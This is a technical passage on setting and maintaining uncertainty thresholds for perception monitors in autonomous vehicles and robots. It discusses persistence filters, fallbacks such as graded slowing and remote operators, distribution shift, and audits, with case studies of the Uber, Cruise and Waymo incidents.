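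Suppose the monitor still flags 10% of correct predictions, but each flag has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The flags then form about 720 runs an hour, with an average length of five images. A rule that requires three flags in a row would leave 461 of these runs. If the flags were independent, they would form 3,240 runs an hour, and the rule would leave 32. The false alarm rate per image is the same in both cases, so the team can't tell from a shuffled set of test images how well a filter will work and needs recordings of whole drives.

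Errors cluster too. If the network confidently misreads a bent sign in every image, all the scores are low and waiting doesn't help. A filter can also miss an error that the monitor flags every time. If a sign is readable only over the last 20 metres, a car at 120 km/h takes about six images of it, so an 8-of-10 rule could never trigger. Once the system has a filter, the miss rate per image no longer describes how the system performs. A team should choose the threshold and the filter together and count missed encounters with a sign instead of missed images.

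### A filter on a small rover

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, tested a filter that takes account of how high the scores are. Their rover follows coloured tape on a floor at up to 0.4 metres a second. The monitor alters each camera image in a way that should have a predictable effect on the steering, then measures how far the network's output is from the expected one. In the most successful version, it mirrors the image, which should reverse the steering angle:

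u = |−s − s_m|

Here s is the steering output for the original image and s_m is the output for the mirrored one. The filter adds up the last ten scores, giving less weight to older ones:

U = u_1 + u_2/2 + u_3/3 + … + u_10/10

where u_1 is the most recent score. Because the weights add up to 2.93, one moderately high score has a limited effect. Suppose the scores jump from zero to a steady level 10% above the one that would just reach the threshold. The alarm then comes after eight images. If they jump to twice that level it comes after two, and at three times the level a single image is enough. A k-of-n rule would treat all three cases alike.

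Ayerdi and colleagues set the threshold 10% above the highest score in seven laps without incident, about four minutes of driving. They did not use any of the model's errors to set it. By the rank argument, a new comparable lap would have a one in eight chance of exceeding the highest score from those seven. The 10% margin lowers that chance, but the size of the reduction can't be calculated without knowing the distribution of the scores.

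With the mirrored images, the monitor gave no false alarms in another 30 laps of the same circuit. Those laps took only 18 minutes, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to ten false alarms an hour. On a second circuit, the monitor gave false alarms in three of 35 laps. The 35 laps took about 14 minutes, so the rate was about 13 an hour. When the researchers added disturbances too mild to push the rover off the track, the monitor gave false alarms in up to 53% of laps.

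The monitor caught every run in which a badly trained network drove off the track, but only 35% to 65% of those in which the researchers had degraded the images or changed the surroundings. Part of the difference is due to how long the rover took to leave the track. With badly trained networks it took 20 to 40 seconds on average, and requiring the alarm four seconds earlier made almost no difference to the monitor's performance. With degraded images it took about five to seven seconds, and requiring the alarm one or two seconds earlier made all the monitors in the comparison perform much worse.

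Computing the score also takes time. On the rover's own processor, 16 dropout runs took 0.175 seconds, longer than the 0.1 seconds between images. The detection results came from recordings in which the rover did not react to alarms, so they don't show how many departures from the track the monitor would have prevented.

### One second of suppressed braking

Uber's self-driving test cars once had a much cruder filter, a fixed pause before emergency braking. In March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data.

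| Seconds before impact | State of the perception system | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects a "vehicle" outside the car's path | Continues at 44 mph |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Class switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Continues at 45 mph |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", predicted to be stationary | Continues at 45 mph |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
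| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path | One-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | "Bicycle", still in the path | Gradual slowdown and first warning sound |
| 0 | | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

Uber called the pause "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would require hard or abrupt braking, and it gave the system time to verify the hazard or the human operator time to take over. The company told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

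The car travelled about 19 metres during the pause. Braking at once would probably not have prevented the collision, because stopping from 43 mph at the system's limit of 7 m/s² takes about 27 metres and the pedestrian was about 22 metres away. By a rough calculation, full braking from that moment could have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, but the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have made the reduction much smaller. Even after the pause, the system was designed to brake hard only if that could avoid the collision altogether, not if it would only make the collision less severe.

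Like a persistence filter, the pause accepted a delay to avoid false alarms, but it was triggered by a predicted collision rather than by a doubtful classification, as an uncertainty threshold would be. The classification had already been in doubt before the pause, and each time the class changed, the system discarded the object's tracking history, so it repeatedly treated a moving person as stationary. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that check whether predictions are consistent from one image to the next. Such a monitor could have reacted to the class changes 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres away and needed about 28 metres to stop. It is unknown how often the monitor would also have slowed the car for harmless objects.

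The operator was the fallback, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. She was looking down at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. A persistence filter is especially risky when the fallback also takes time to respond, because the two delays add up.

Uber later shortened the pause in stages, then removed it, and reported no increase in hard braking caused by false detections. Uber had also changed other software by then, including the part that discarded tracking histories, so this doesn't prove the pause had been unnecessary. In a simulation of the crash, the September 2018 software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Better perception had greatly reduced the tradeoff between delay and false alarms.

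### Choosing a fallback

Ferreira and colleagues point out that most studies of perception monitors don't examine what the vehicle should do after a flag. The choice of fallback largely determines how bad a false alarm is.

| Fallback | Effect of a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Lost time and a risk of being hit from behind | Can be dangerous on a fast road |
| Graded slowing | A small loss of speed | The car keeps moving on a doubtful prediction |
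| Second sensor | Little, if the sensor settles the doubt | May not measure the missing information |
| Remote operator | A wait for an answer | Slow, and many vehicles may ask at once |

Stopping on a motorway can create a new hazard, even if it seems the safest response. Pulling over first avoids blocking the lane, but the vehicle has to keep driving with sensors that may be unreliable.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 showed that pulling over can be dangerous. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which pulling over would have been the normal response. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following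 month to change this behaviour.

In this crash, the manoeuvre meant to reduce risk caused serious harm, so the assumption that a fallback is safer than acting on the prediction needs testing. The tests should cover the situations where the vehicle will use the fallback, including those where the perception system has misidentified what happened. The crash provides no evidence about where to set an uncertainty threshold because, as far as is known, none was involved.

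A second sensor can make a manoeuvre unnecessary. A laser scanner can confirm that there is an obstacle ahead when the camera-based detection is uncertain, but it can't distinguish a 30 sign from an 80 sign. Ferreira and colleagues likewise say that simple sensor signals can check where things are but not purely visual categories. They also suggest using a broader class when two narrow ones compete. If a network can't distinguish a car from a truck, the system can label the object a "vehicle", which may be specific enough to act on. For speed limits, the equivalent is to obey the lower of the two candidates until another sign or a map confirms the limit.

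### Slowing in steps

Graded slowing makes each false alarm less disruptive. Even a modest reduction in speed helps because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car at 80% of its original speed needs 64% of the original braking distance, and at 60% it needs 36%.

Manchingal and colleagues built a racing car that classifies the bend ahead and has five such steps. The classifier was correct on 139 of 184 test images (75.54%). At each moment, the car multiplies the speed set by its planning software by a factor that depends on the prediction's entropy.

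| Entropy | Share of requested speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or above | 0% (throttle cut) |

With seven classes, entropy can't exceed 2.81 in base-2 logarithms. The car keeps its full speed until the entropy reaches 78% of that maximum, and does all its slowing between 78% and 93%. The last step is abrupt, so if the entropy moves between 2.59 and 2.61, the car alternates between 60% of the requested speed and no throttle. A team could prevent this by cutting the throttle at 2.6 and restoring it only when the entropy falls below, say, 2.4.

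On a normal track, the car followed the requested speed closely for about the first 35 seconds. Its speed dipped briefly a few times over the next 15 seconds as it approached more complex bends. Between about 50 and 80 seconds, it slowed more sharply and sometimes nearly stopped. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, the entropy often exceeded 2.6 between about 15 and 45 seconds, and the speed repeatedly dropped almost to zero.

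Manchingal and colleagues conclude that the car slowed only when and where the model was least confident. That is true almost by design, because entropy controls the speed. To show that the slowdowns were useful, they would also need to report how often the classifier was wrong when the car slowed. They don't say how often the car slowed when the classifier was correct, so the near-stops on the normal track may have been false alarms.

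The test also doesn't show that slowing prevented accidents. The car plans its path from the positions of individual cones, which it finds with a separate detector and a laser scanner, so a misclassified bend would not necessarily send it off the track. The car did turn an uncertainty score into a speed in real time, and the same steps slowed it much more on the disturbed track than on the normal one.

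### Asking a person for help

A remote operator can resolve doubts that no sensor can, such as whether a police officer is waving the car through. Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing over to a person can be hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction. The vehicle therefore needs a safe way to wait.

The number of operators a fleet needs depends on how many vehicles need help at the same time. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 makes one request per hour, and each request takes an operator 30 seconds to answer. On average, about eight operators are busy. If some event raises the rate to 20 requests per car per hour, the fleet needs 167 operators to keep up. With fewer, the queue grows for as long as the event lasts.

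Something like this happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco and affected up to 130,000 customers at one point. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that cars froze in the middle of rides. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. According to Waymo's account, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sudden rise in requests caused a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion.

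According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the road could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as independent. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves.

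A confirmation request is comparable to abstention because the car withholds a decision and waits for a fallback. But Waymo doesn't identify an uncertainty score as the trigger, and the requests may have followed a rule about dark traffic signals. The flagged rate also can't be calculated without knowing at how many of the 7,000 crossings a car asked for help.

The case still shows that a flagged rate measured on ordinary days is a poor guide to a day when thousands of vehicles meet the same unusual condition, and that a shared fallback can fail just when most of them need it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes the company's remedy, which is to give the cars more information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests without making the cars less cautious everywhere, but it only helps with a condition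 that Waymo has already identified.

### The threshold as a safety mechanism

Safety engineers already have a framework for devices that detect a fault and react to it. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, connect uncertainty scores to ISO 26262, the main international standard on faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. The process starts with hazards to the whole vehicle, because a neural network isn't safe or unsafe on its own. Engineers derive requirements for each component and then take three steps:

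1. List the faults that could violate a requirement. "Misclassification" is too vague, and "pedestrian mistaken for a car" is better.
2. Design a way to detect each fault in operation.
3. Design a reaction that keeps the fault from causing harm.

An uncertainty threshold belongs to the second step. In the standard, a mechanism's diagnostic coverage is the share of faults it detects. For an abstention threshold, this is 1 minus the miss rate, or 95% in the running example. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that teams should measure this coverage directly instead of trying to establish what a given uncertainty value means. A fault is either present or absent, so all that matters is whether the score crosses the threshold when a fault is present.

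This supports setting the threshold from errors, but coverage, like the miss rate, does not account for false alarms. When measured on single images, it does not account for time either. ISO 26262 uses the term "fault-tolerant time interval" for the time between a fault and the hazardous event it can cause. The system has to compute the score, wait for the persistence filter and carry out the fallback within that interval, so an error flagged too late for this is effectively missed.

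The framework also needs extending to cover neural networks. Engineers normally use such mechanisms against random hardware faults and are expected to fix software faults, which are systematic. Aravantinos and Schlicht reply that a network's errors look random in practice, because moving a pedestrian slightly in the image can change the output unpredictably. The comparison is useful but limited, because every car with the same network will tend to misread the same sign, whereas worn components fail independently from one car to another.

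### What the rules require on false activation

The US rule on automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, includes tests for false activation. In one test, a car drives over a steel plate in the road at 80 km/h, and in another it passes between two parked cars. Automatic braking must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the deceleration from any manual braking. The US road-safety regulator adopted the rule in 2024 and set a deadline of September 2029 for most new cars.

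These tests show whether two well-known triggers set off the brakes, but not how many false alarms a car will have per hour. They also measure only braking, so a monitor that slowed the car gently at every flag would stay below 0.25 g, however often it did so.

ISO 21448 is broader and covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. One example is unnecessary braking because a camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. The standard, which replaced a preliminary version in 2022, sets no universal limit on false activations. The manufacturer has to define an acceptable level of risk and provide evidence that the vehicle meets it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach and that of ISO 26262 to AI components, and also leaves the numbers to the manufacturer. It is a "publicly available specification", which has a lower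 status than a full ISO standard.

If a manufacturer set a limit of one unnecessary emergency stop per 10,000 hours, it would need about 30,000 hours of representative driving with no such stops to show with 95% confidence that the vehicle meets the limit. At ten images a second, that is more than a billion images.

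## When operating conditions differ from the test set

The miss rates and false alarm rates measured in testing apply only to inputs like those in the test set. If the data in operation differ from the test data, which is called a distribution shift, the scores can change while the threshold stays the same. Changing the model can have the same effect.

### How a threshold fails after deployment

Suppose a city introduces a new design of temporary speed-limit sign, and the sign reader in the running example often misreads it with high confidence. In the next 10,000 images, the network makes its usual 200 errors and another 100 on the new signs. The monitor catches only 30 of the extra errors, so it now misses 80 of the 300 errors. The flagged rate hardly changes, so the company running the cars would see nothing unusual.

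At night, correct predictions can become uncertain. Suppose darkness doubles the number of errors to 400 and raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 40%. If the monitor still catches 95% of the errors, it flags 42% of the images.

| | Test set | New signs | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 10,000 images | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 27% | 5% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 40% |
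| Flagged rate | 11.7% | 11.9% | 42.2% |
| Remaining error rate | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The same loss of confidence can make an object detector miss objects, because the system usually discards low-confidence detections. Taylor and colleagues set a threshold on images from clear days, with an allowed miss rate of 20%. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% of the objects. A separate threshold for each condition brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced the many false detections reported earlier. This approach also requires the vehicle to identify the current condition, and the researchers' methods for estimating the weather from the camera alone couldn't recognize fog.

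A new version of the model can change the scale of the scores. The ten errors have entropies from 0.31 to 1.10, and a threshold of 0.62 misses one of them. If retraining makes the network more confident and multiplies every entropy by 0.7, the same threshold misses seven. Multiplying the threshold by 0.7 as well would restore the old result, because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

Real models differ by more than this. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six language models that decide when a software assistant should offer help. The threshold that gave 2% false alarms varied more than threefold among them, and the models' headline results did not show whether a threshold taken from one model would be too high or too low for another.

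*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes a remedy for detectors of malicious activity. After each retraining, the developers use harmless examples to convert the new model's raw scores into false alarm rates. A sign-reading team could likewise replace each score with the share of correct predictions that score at least as high. A threshold of 0.10 on this scale would flag 10% of correct predictions in every version, as long as conditions stayed the same. The miss rate could still change, so the team would also have to check the new version's errors.

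### Preparing for threats in advance

A team might try to prepare for a shift by adding unusual images to the data used to set the threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* with 24 monitors, one for each combination of three image collections, two networks and four kinds of score. The collections were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The scores were confidence, a related score called energy, and two measures of how unusual the network's internal features are.

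The study tested each monitor against nine threats. Three were collections of images from classes the network had never seen, three were changes to brightness, pixelation and blur, and three were adversarial attacks, which deliberately alter an image to cause an error. For each threat, the study compared four datasets for setting the threshold.

| Set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered images from the network's usual source |
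| Ordinary and target | The same, plus images with the threat under test |
| Ordinary and others | The same ordinary images, plus the other eight threats |
| Ordinary and all | The same ordinary images, plus all nine threats |

They then evaluated every threshold on separate images, some ordinary and some with the target threat.

Dang and colleagues first chose the thresholds that maximised F1. In 116 of the 864 runs, the threshold rejected every evaluation image. They attribute this to the unequal numbers of errors and correct predictions. If 60% of a set are errors, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.75, which a mediocre monitor may be unable to beat, compared with 0.04 if only 2% are errors.

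They tried two ways around this. The first repeated examples from the smaller group until the groups were similar in size, then maximised F1. The second maximised the geometric mean, which doesn't depend on group sizes. In general, balanced F1 caught more errors and the geometric mean caused fewer false alarms.

Knowing the coming threat gave the best thresholds with either measure. Adding all nine threats was no better than adding the eight others, presumably because images of the coming threat were only a small part of the mix. When the threat was unknown, ordinary images and the geometric mean worked best. Dang and colleagues compared this combination with the eight-threat mix and balanced F1. It gave better geometric means on the evaluation data, and the F1 scores did not differ significantly.

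### Why a mix of threats doesn't help

To explain this, Dang and colleagues examined the scores of one monitor, which used distances between internal features to catch errors on CIFAR-10 images altered by the FGSM attack. The table shows their results converted into miss rates and false alarm rates.

| Threshold-setting set | Geometric mean: miss rate | Geometric mean: false alarm rate | Balanced F1: miss rate | Balanced F1: false alarm rate |
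|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9% | 32% | 3% | 45% |
| Ordinary and target | 12% | 29% | 9% | 32% |
| Ordinary and others | 39% | 16% | 6% | 35% |

The monitor had the same AUROC, 0.848, in all six cases, so the differences come entirely from the position of the threshold.

The eight other threats spread out the scores of both correct predictions and errors. The monitor gave some altered images very high scores even though the network still classified them correctly. The geometric mean therefore gave a high threshold, to avoid false alarms on these images. Other alterations were barely visible but still caused errors, some of which had low scores. Balanced F1 gave a low threshold to catch them. Neither threshold suited the FGSM images, whose scores covered a narrower range.

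With ordinary images alone, the misclassified images scored close to the correctly classified ones, so the thresholds were somewhat low. The thresholds still worked well here, partly because FGSM produces images that closely resemble the originals. They may work less well against other threats.

The winning set also contained ordinary and threatened images in the same proportions as the evaluation set. A vehicle team can't count on that advantage, because nobody knows in advance what share of next year's images will show fog. A team that has examples of a threat would also usually train the network on them. The statistical tests compare rankings, so they show which set tends to give better thresholds but not how much better they are.

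For a sign reader, it makes sense to include rain and darkness if the vehicle will drive in them, roughly as often as it will encounter them, and to leave out a random assortment of other distortions. Dang and colleagues suggest that a narrower family of related threats might still help, but they didn't test this.

### Two thresholds for camera and lidar

Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Confidence*, combine abstention with a conformal guarantee. Instead of one label, their system produces a set of plausible labels, and it withholds the prediction altogether if the uncertainty is too high. It sets a separate threshold for each of these decisions:

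1. For each labelled image in the threshold-setting set, compute s = −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true label.
2. Set the conformal threshold at roughly the 90th percentile of these values. For a new image, the set contains every label whose −log p is at or below this threshold.
3. Set the abstention threshold where Youden's index is highest, and abstain when −log p exceeds it.

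If new images are exchangeable with the old ones, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. This share is called the coverage.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional object shapes that they used in place of lidar data. They simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur at five levels of severity.

| Data | Abstention under mild disturbance | Highest abstention |
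|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 26% in fog, 27% with motion blur | 58% with motion blur |
| ImageNet | about 50% | 63.4% in rain |
| ModelNet40 | 13.5% to 14.5% | 46% in rain |

The system abstained more often as conditions got worse, as it should. But it already abstained on half of the ImageNet photographs in mild conditions, so its availability was low to begin with.

The coverage guarantee no longer held under the shift. On CIFAR-100, coverage fell from 92.3% to 77.2% as motion blur increased, so the set left out the true label more than twice as often as the promised 10%. On ModelNet40, coverage fell to about 84.5%. For ImageNet in fog, it stayed at 90% or above, but the sets of labels grew. Across all the ImageNet tests, the average set grew from about 9 labels to 21, which is too many to be much use in deciding whether to brake.

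It is also unclear how well the abstention threshold separates errors from correct predictions. Kumar and colleagues report AUROCs of up to 0.995, but they don't define which predictions the system should have withheld or say which label's probability the rule uses in operation. If the AUROCs use the true label's probability, they have the same flaw as the distances to the true class in the study by Sikar and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues also give no miss rate or false alarm rate at their chosen threshold.

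The guarantee depends on new images being exchangeable with the old ones, and the disturbed images were not. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises theoretical results showing that a guarantee for any distribution and any shift requires assuming some structure in the problem or letting the system abstain on some inputs. Abstention can therefore help under a shift, but the coverage guarantee of Kumar and colleagues comes from the conformal threshold alone. *ShiftGuard* limits its own guarantee to new images from the same population as the images used to set its threshold.

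### Thresholds that adapt in operation

Some systems instead adjust the threshold as they receive labelled results. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, designed one for inputs that belong to none of the model's classes. They treat accepting such an input as the dangerous mistake and aim to do so with at most 5% of them. The same procedure could be used for misclassified inputs:

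1. Start with a threshold that flags every input, and have a person label each one.
2. Use the labels to estimate the miss rate at each possible threshold, and add a margin for the size of the sample.
3. Choose the threshold that flags the fewest inputs while keeping the estimate plus the margin at or below 5%.
4. Continue to label every flagged input and a random 20% of accepted ones, and update the threshold as labels arrive.

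In simulations, the system could not accept any inputs until people had labelled about 350 unusual ones. This took 1,770 inputs when 20% were unusual and 14,167 when 2.5% were. A classifier with a 2% error rate would make about that many errors in 17,700 images.

The system can adapt to changing conditions by using only its most recent labels. If the estimated miss rate exceeds 5% by more than the margin, the system can discard its old labels and go back to flagging everything. Flagging everything is reasonable in a hospital, where a doctor can read every scan, but a car on a motorway would have to pull off the road before doing so.

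*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) extends the method by retraining the score as well as moving the threshold. In some tests, this let the system accept over 40% more of the ordinary inputs within the same 5% limit. But both methods temporarily exceeded the limit when new unusual inputs looked more like ordinary inputs than the earlier unusual ones had. The retrained score was worse at first because it had specialised in the earlier inputs. Yamada and colleagues leave changes such as noise and lower resolution to future work, so the results don't show how the method would handle a dirty lens.

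Controlling the error rate at least tends to make the system abstain more often when the score is poor. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes an adaptive method for language models that answer questions. In one test, random noise replaced the score half of the time. The error rate still moved back towards its target, but more slowly, and the system abstained more.

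### How adaptation can hide danger

A system that adjusts its threshold to keep alarms rare can become less cautious exactly when errors are becoming more common. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, measured this on simulated robot arms. Their monitor gives each attempt at a task a risk score and raises an alarm if the highest score exceeds a threshold t. After an attempt, the threshold changes by

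0.05 × (a − 0.1)

where a is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 if there wasn't. An alarm therefore raises the threshold by 0.045, and an attempt without one lowers it by 0.005. The changes balance when there is an alarm on one attempt in ten.

Jadhav and colleagues apply the rule only after successful attempts, because an alarm on a failing attempt is correct. In one group of tasks, the monitor gave false alarms on 8.2% of successes and flagged 94.1% of failures. When they applied the rule after every attempt, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29.4% of failures because each correct alarm had raised the threshold. If a third of attempts fail and the rule allows alarms on only a tenth of all attempts, the monitor can flag at most 30% of failures.

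The 94.1% makes the monitor look better than it is. Failed attempts in the simulation ran until the time limit, so on these tasks a simple timer could have flagged every failure with about 10% false alarms. The comparison between the two ways of updating the threshold is still fair because both used the same monitor.

Learning only from successes does not remove the danger either, because it controls the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. In the night example, the false alarm rate rose to 40%. Suppose an adaptive system raises the threshold until the rate is back at 10%, and the monitor then catches only 240 of the 400 errors. It also flags 960 correct predictions, so it flags 12.0% of the images in total. This is almost the same as on the test set, but the remaining error rate is 1.6% instead of 0.1%. Passengers would notice fewer interruptions and might think the problem had gone away.

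It seems safest to let the system lower the threshold by itself but to require new evidence about misses before anyone raises it. Taylor and colleagues plan something similar for their detector. It would use either the user's preferred setting or the one needed to meet the miss limit in the current weather, whichever is more cautious.

Sometimes no threshold will work, because errors no longer tend to have higher scores than correct predictions. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, in which the robot switched to a new task and a new version of its control model without notice. The original monitor's average AUROC was 0.62 on the old task and 0.54 after the switch, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

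Refitting the monitor's last layer after each run raised the AUROC to 0.66. However, the refitted monitor was worse than the original before any switch and no better in the first ten runs after one. Refitting also requires feedback on whether each run succeeded. A robot can usually detect whether it picked up a cup, but a car that misreads a speed limit may never get that feedback.

### Auditing accepted predictions

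The main difficulty in maintaining a threshold is that people rarely check accepted predictions, so they don't find the errors among them. The best remedy is to have people label a random sample of the accepted images.

For every prediction, the vehicle should log the score, the predicted class, whether the monitor flagged the prediction, the threshold, the software version, the time, the place and the weather. It also needs to keep the images of flagged predictions and of a random sample of accepted ones. The sampling must not depend on the score and should use one image per sign.

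Suppose reviewers label all the flagged images in the running example and find 190 errors. They also label a random 20% of the 8,830 accepted images, or 1,766, and find two more errors. Each audited image represents five accepted ones, so the estimated number of missed errors is ten. In general,

estimated miss rate = (m/p) / (f + m/p)

where f is the number of flagged errors, m is the number of errors found in the audit and p is the share of accepted images audited. Here the estimate is 10/200, or 5%. Vishwakarma and colleagues use the same weighting.

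An estimate based on two errors is very rough. For a count of two, the 95% interval is about 0.24 to 7.2, which corresponds to a miss rate of 0.6% to 16%. An audit of this size can't confirm that the monitor still meets a 5% limit.

It can, however, reveal a large change. Suppose the team audits 1,000 accepted images a month and investigates whenever it finds five or more errors.

| Missed errors per 10,000 inputs | Errors expected in the audit | Chance of an investigation |
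|---|---|---|
| 10, as in the test set | 1.1 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 2.3 | 8% |
| 40 | 4.5 | 48% |
| 80, as with the new signs | 9.1 | 95% |

The audit would almost certainly detect the problem with the new signs within two months, even though the flagged rate had barely changed. But it would usually fail to detect a doubling of missed errors. Detecting a doubling 95% of the time, with a 5% chance of a needless investigation, would require auditing about 15,000 images.

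A fleet can support larger audits than a single vehicle can, but the team shouldn't rely only on pooled results. If the new signs are all in one city, a national sample may contain very few of them. The team should also audit each main condition and region separately, and take extra samples after a known change. If it samples some groups more heavily than others, it should count each error as 1 divided by the chance that its image was selected.

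### When to set a new threshold

Several signs should lead to a new threshold, or at least an investigation.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model, camera, image-processing step or number of runs | Recompute the scores and derive a new threshold before release |
| An audit finds too many missed errors | Lower the threshold or restrict driving in those conditions, then collect more errors |
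| The flagged rate rises in one condition | Label flagged images to find out whether errors or false alarms have increased |
| The flagged rate falls for no known reason | Check whether the scores have changed scale |

The first row includes changes that look harmless, such as processing eight images at a time instead of one. Taylor and colleagues found that this change cut one detector's average precision, a common measure of accuracy, from 45.1 to 10.7. The code did not correct for the padding that makes images in a batch the same size, so the predicted boxes ended up far from the objects. A team can catch such problems by running the same stored images through every new software version and comparing the outputs and scores with those from the previous version.

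Automatic tests for a shift are useful but shouldn't be used to make the decision. Rabanser and Papernot recommend statistical tests that compare the network's internal features on old and new data. These tests don't need labels, but they respond to any change in the images, including changes that cause no errors. They can also be slow; in one group of simulated tasks, the drift test used by Jadhav and colleagues gave its warning a median of 17 attempts late. In all six groups of tasks, refitting the whole monitor on recent data after each warning made it worse at ranking failures than leaving it unchanged. A better response to a warning is a larger audit and, where the fallback allows it, a lower threshold.

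### The trouble with collecting only flagged cases

Flagged images are the easiest place to find new errors, because the vehicle has already stored them and a remote operator may have labelled some. But a list drawn only from flagged images leaves out every error that scored below the current threshold.

Suppose nothing changes in the running example, and the team updates the threshold regularly with the low-quantile rule and an allowed miss rate of 5%. The original threshold catches 190 of the 200 errors. At the first update, the list contains only those 190, and the rule allows the monitor to miss nine of them. The new threshold is higher and catches 181, and the next one catches 172. After nine updates, the monitor catches 123 errors and misses 77, a true miss rate of 38.5%. At each update, the team's data would show a miss rate of 5% or less.

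The minimum rule avoids this steady rise, but it can't correct a threshold that is already too high. The lowest score among the flagged errors is never below the current threshold, so the rule can't lower it, however many confident errors the network makes.

Retraining the network on flagged errors also raises the miss rate. The network learns to handle low-confidence inputs but gets no examples of its high-confidence errors. Those then make up a larger share of the remaining errors, even if the total number of errors falls.

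Adding the audited errors with their weights corrects the threshold. In the example with a 20% audit, the two errors found among accepted images count as five each. They account for all ten misses the rule allows, so the threshold does not change.
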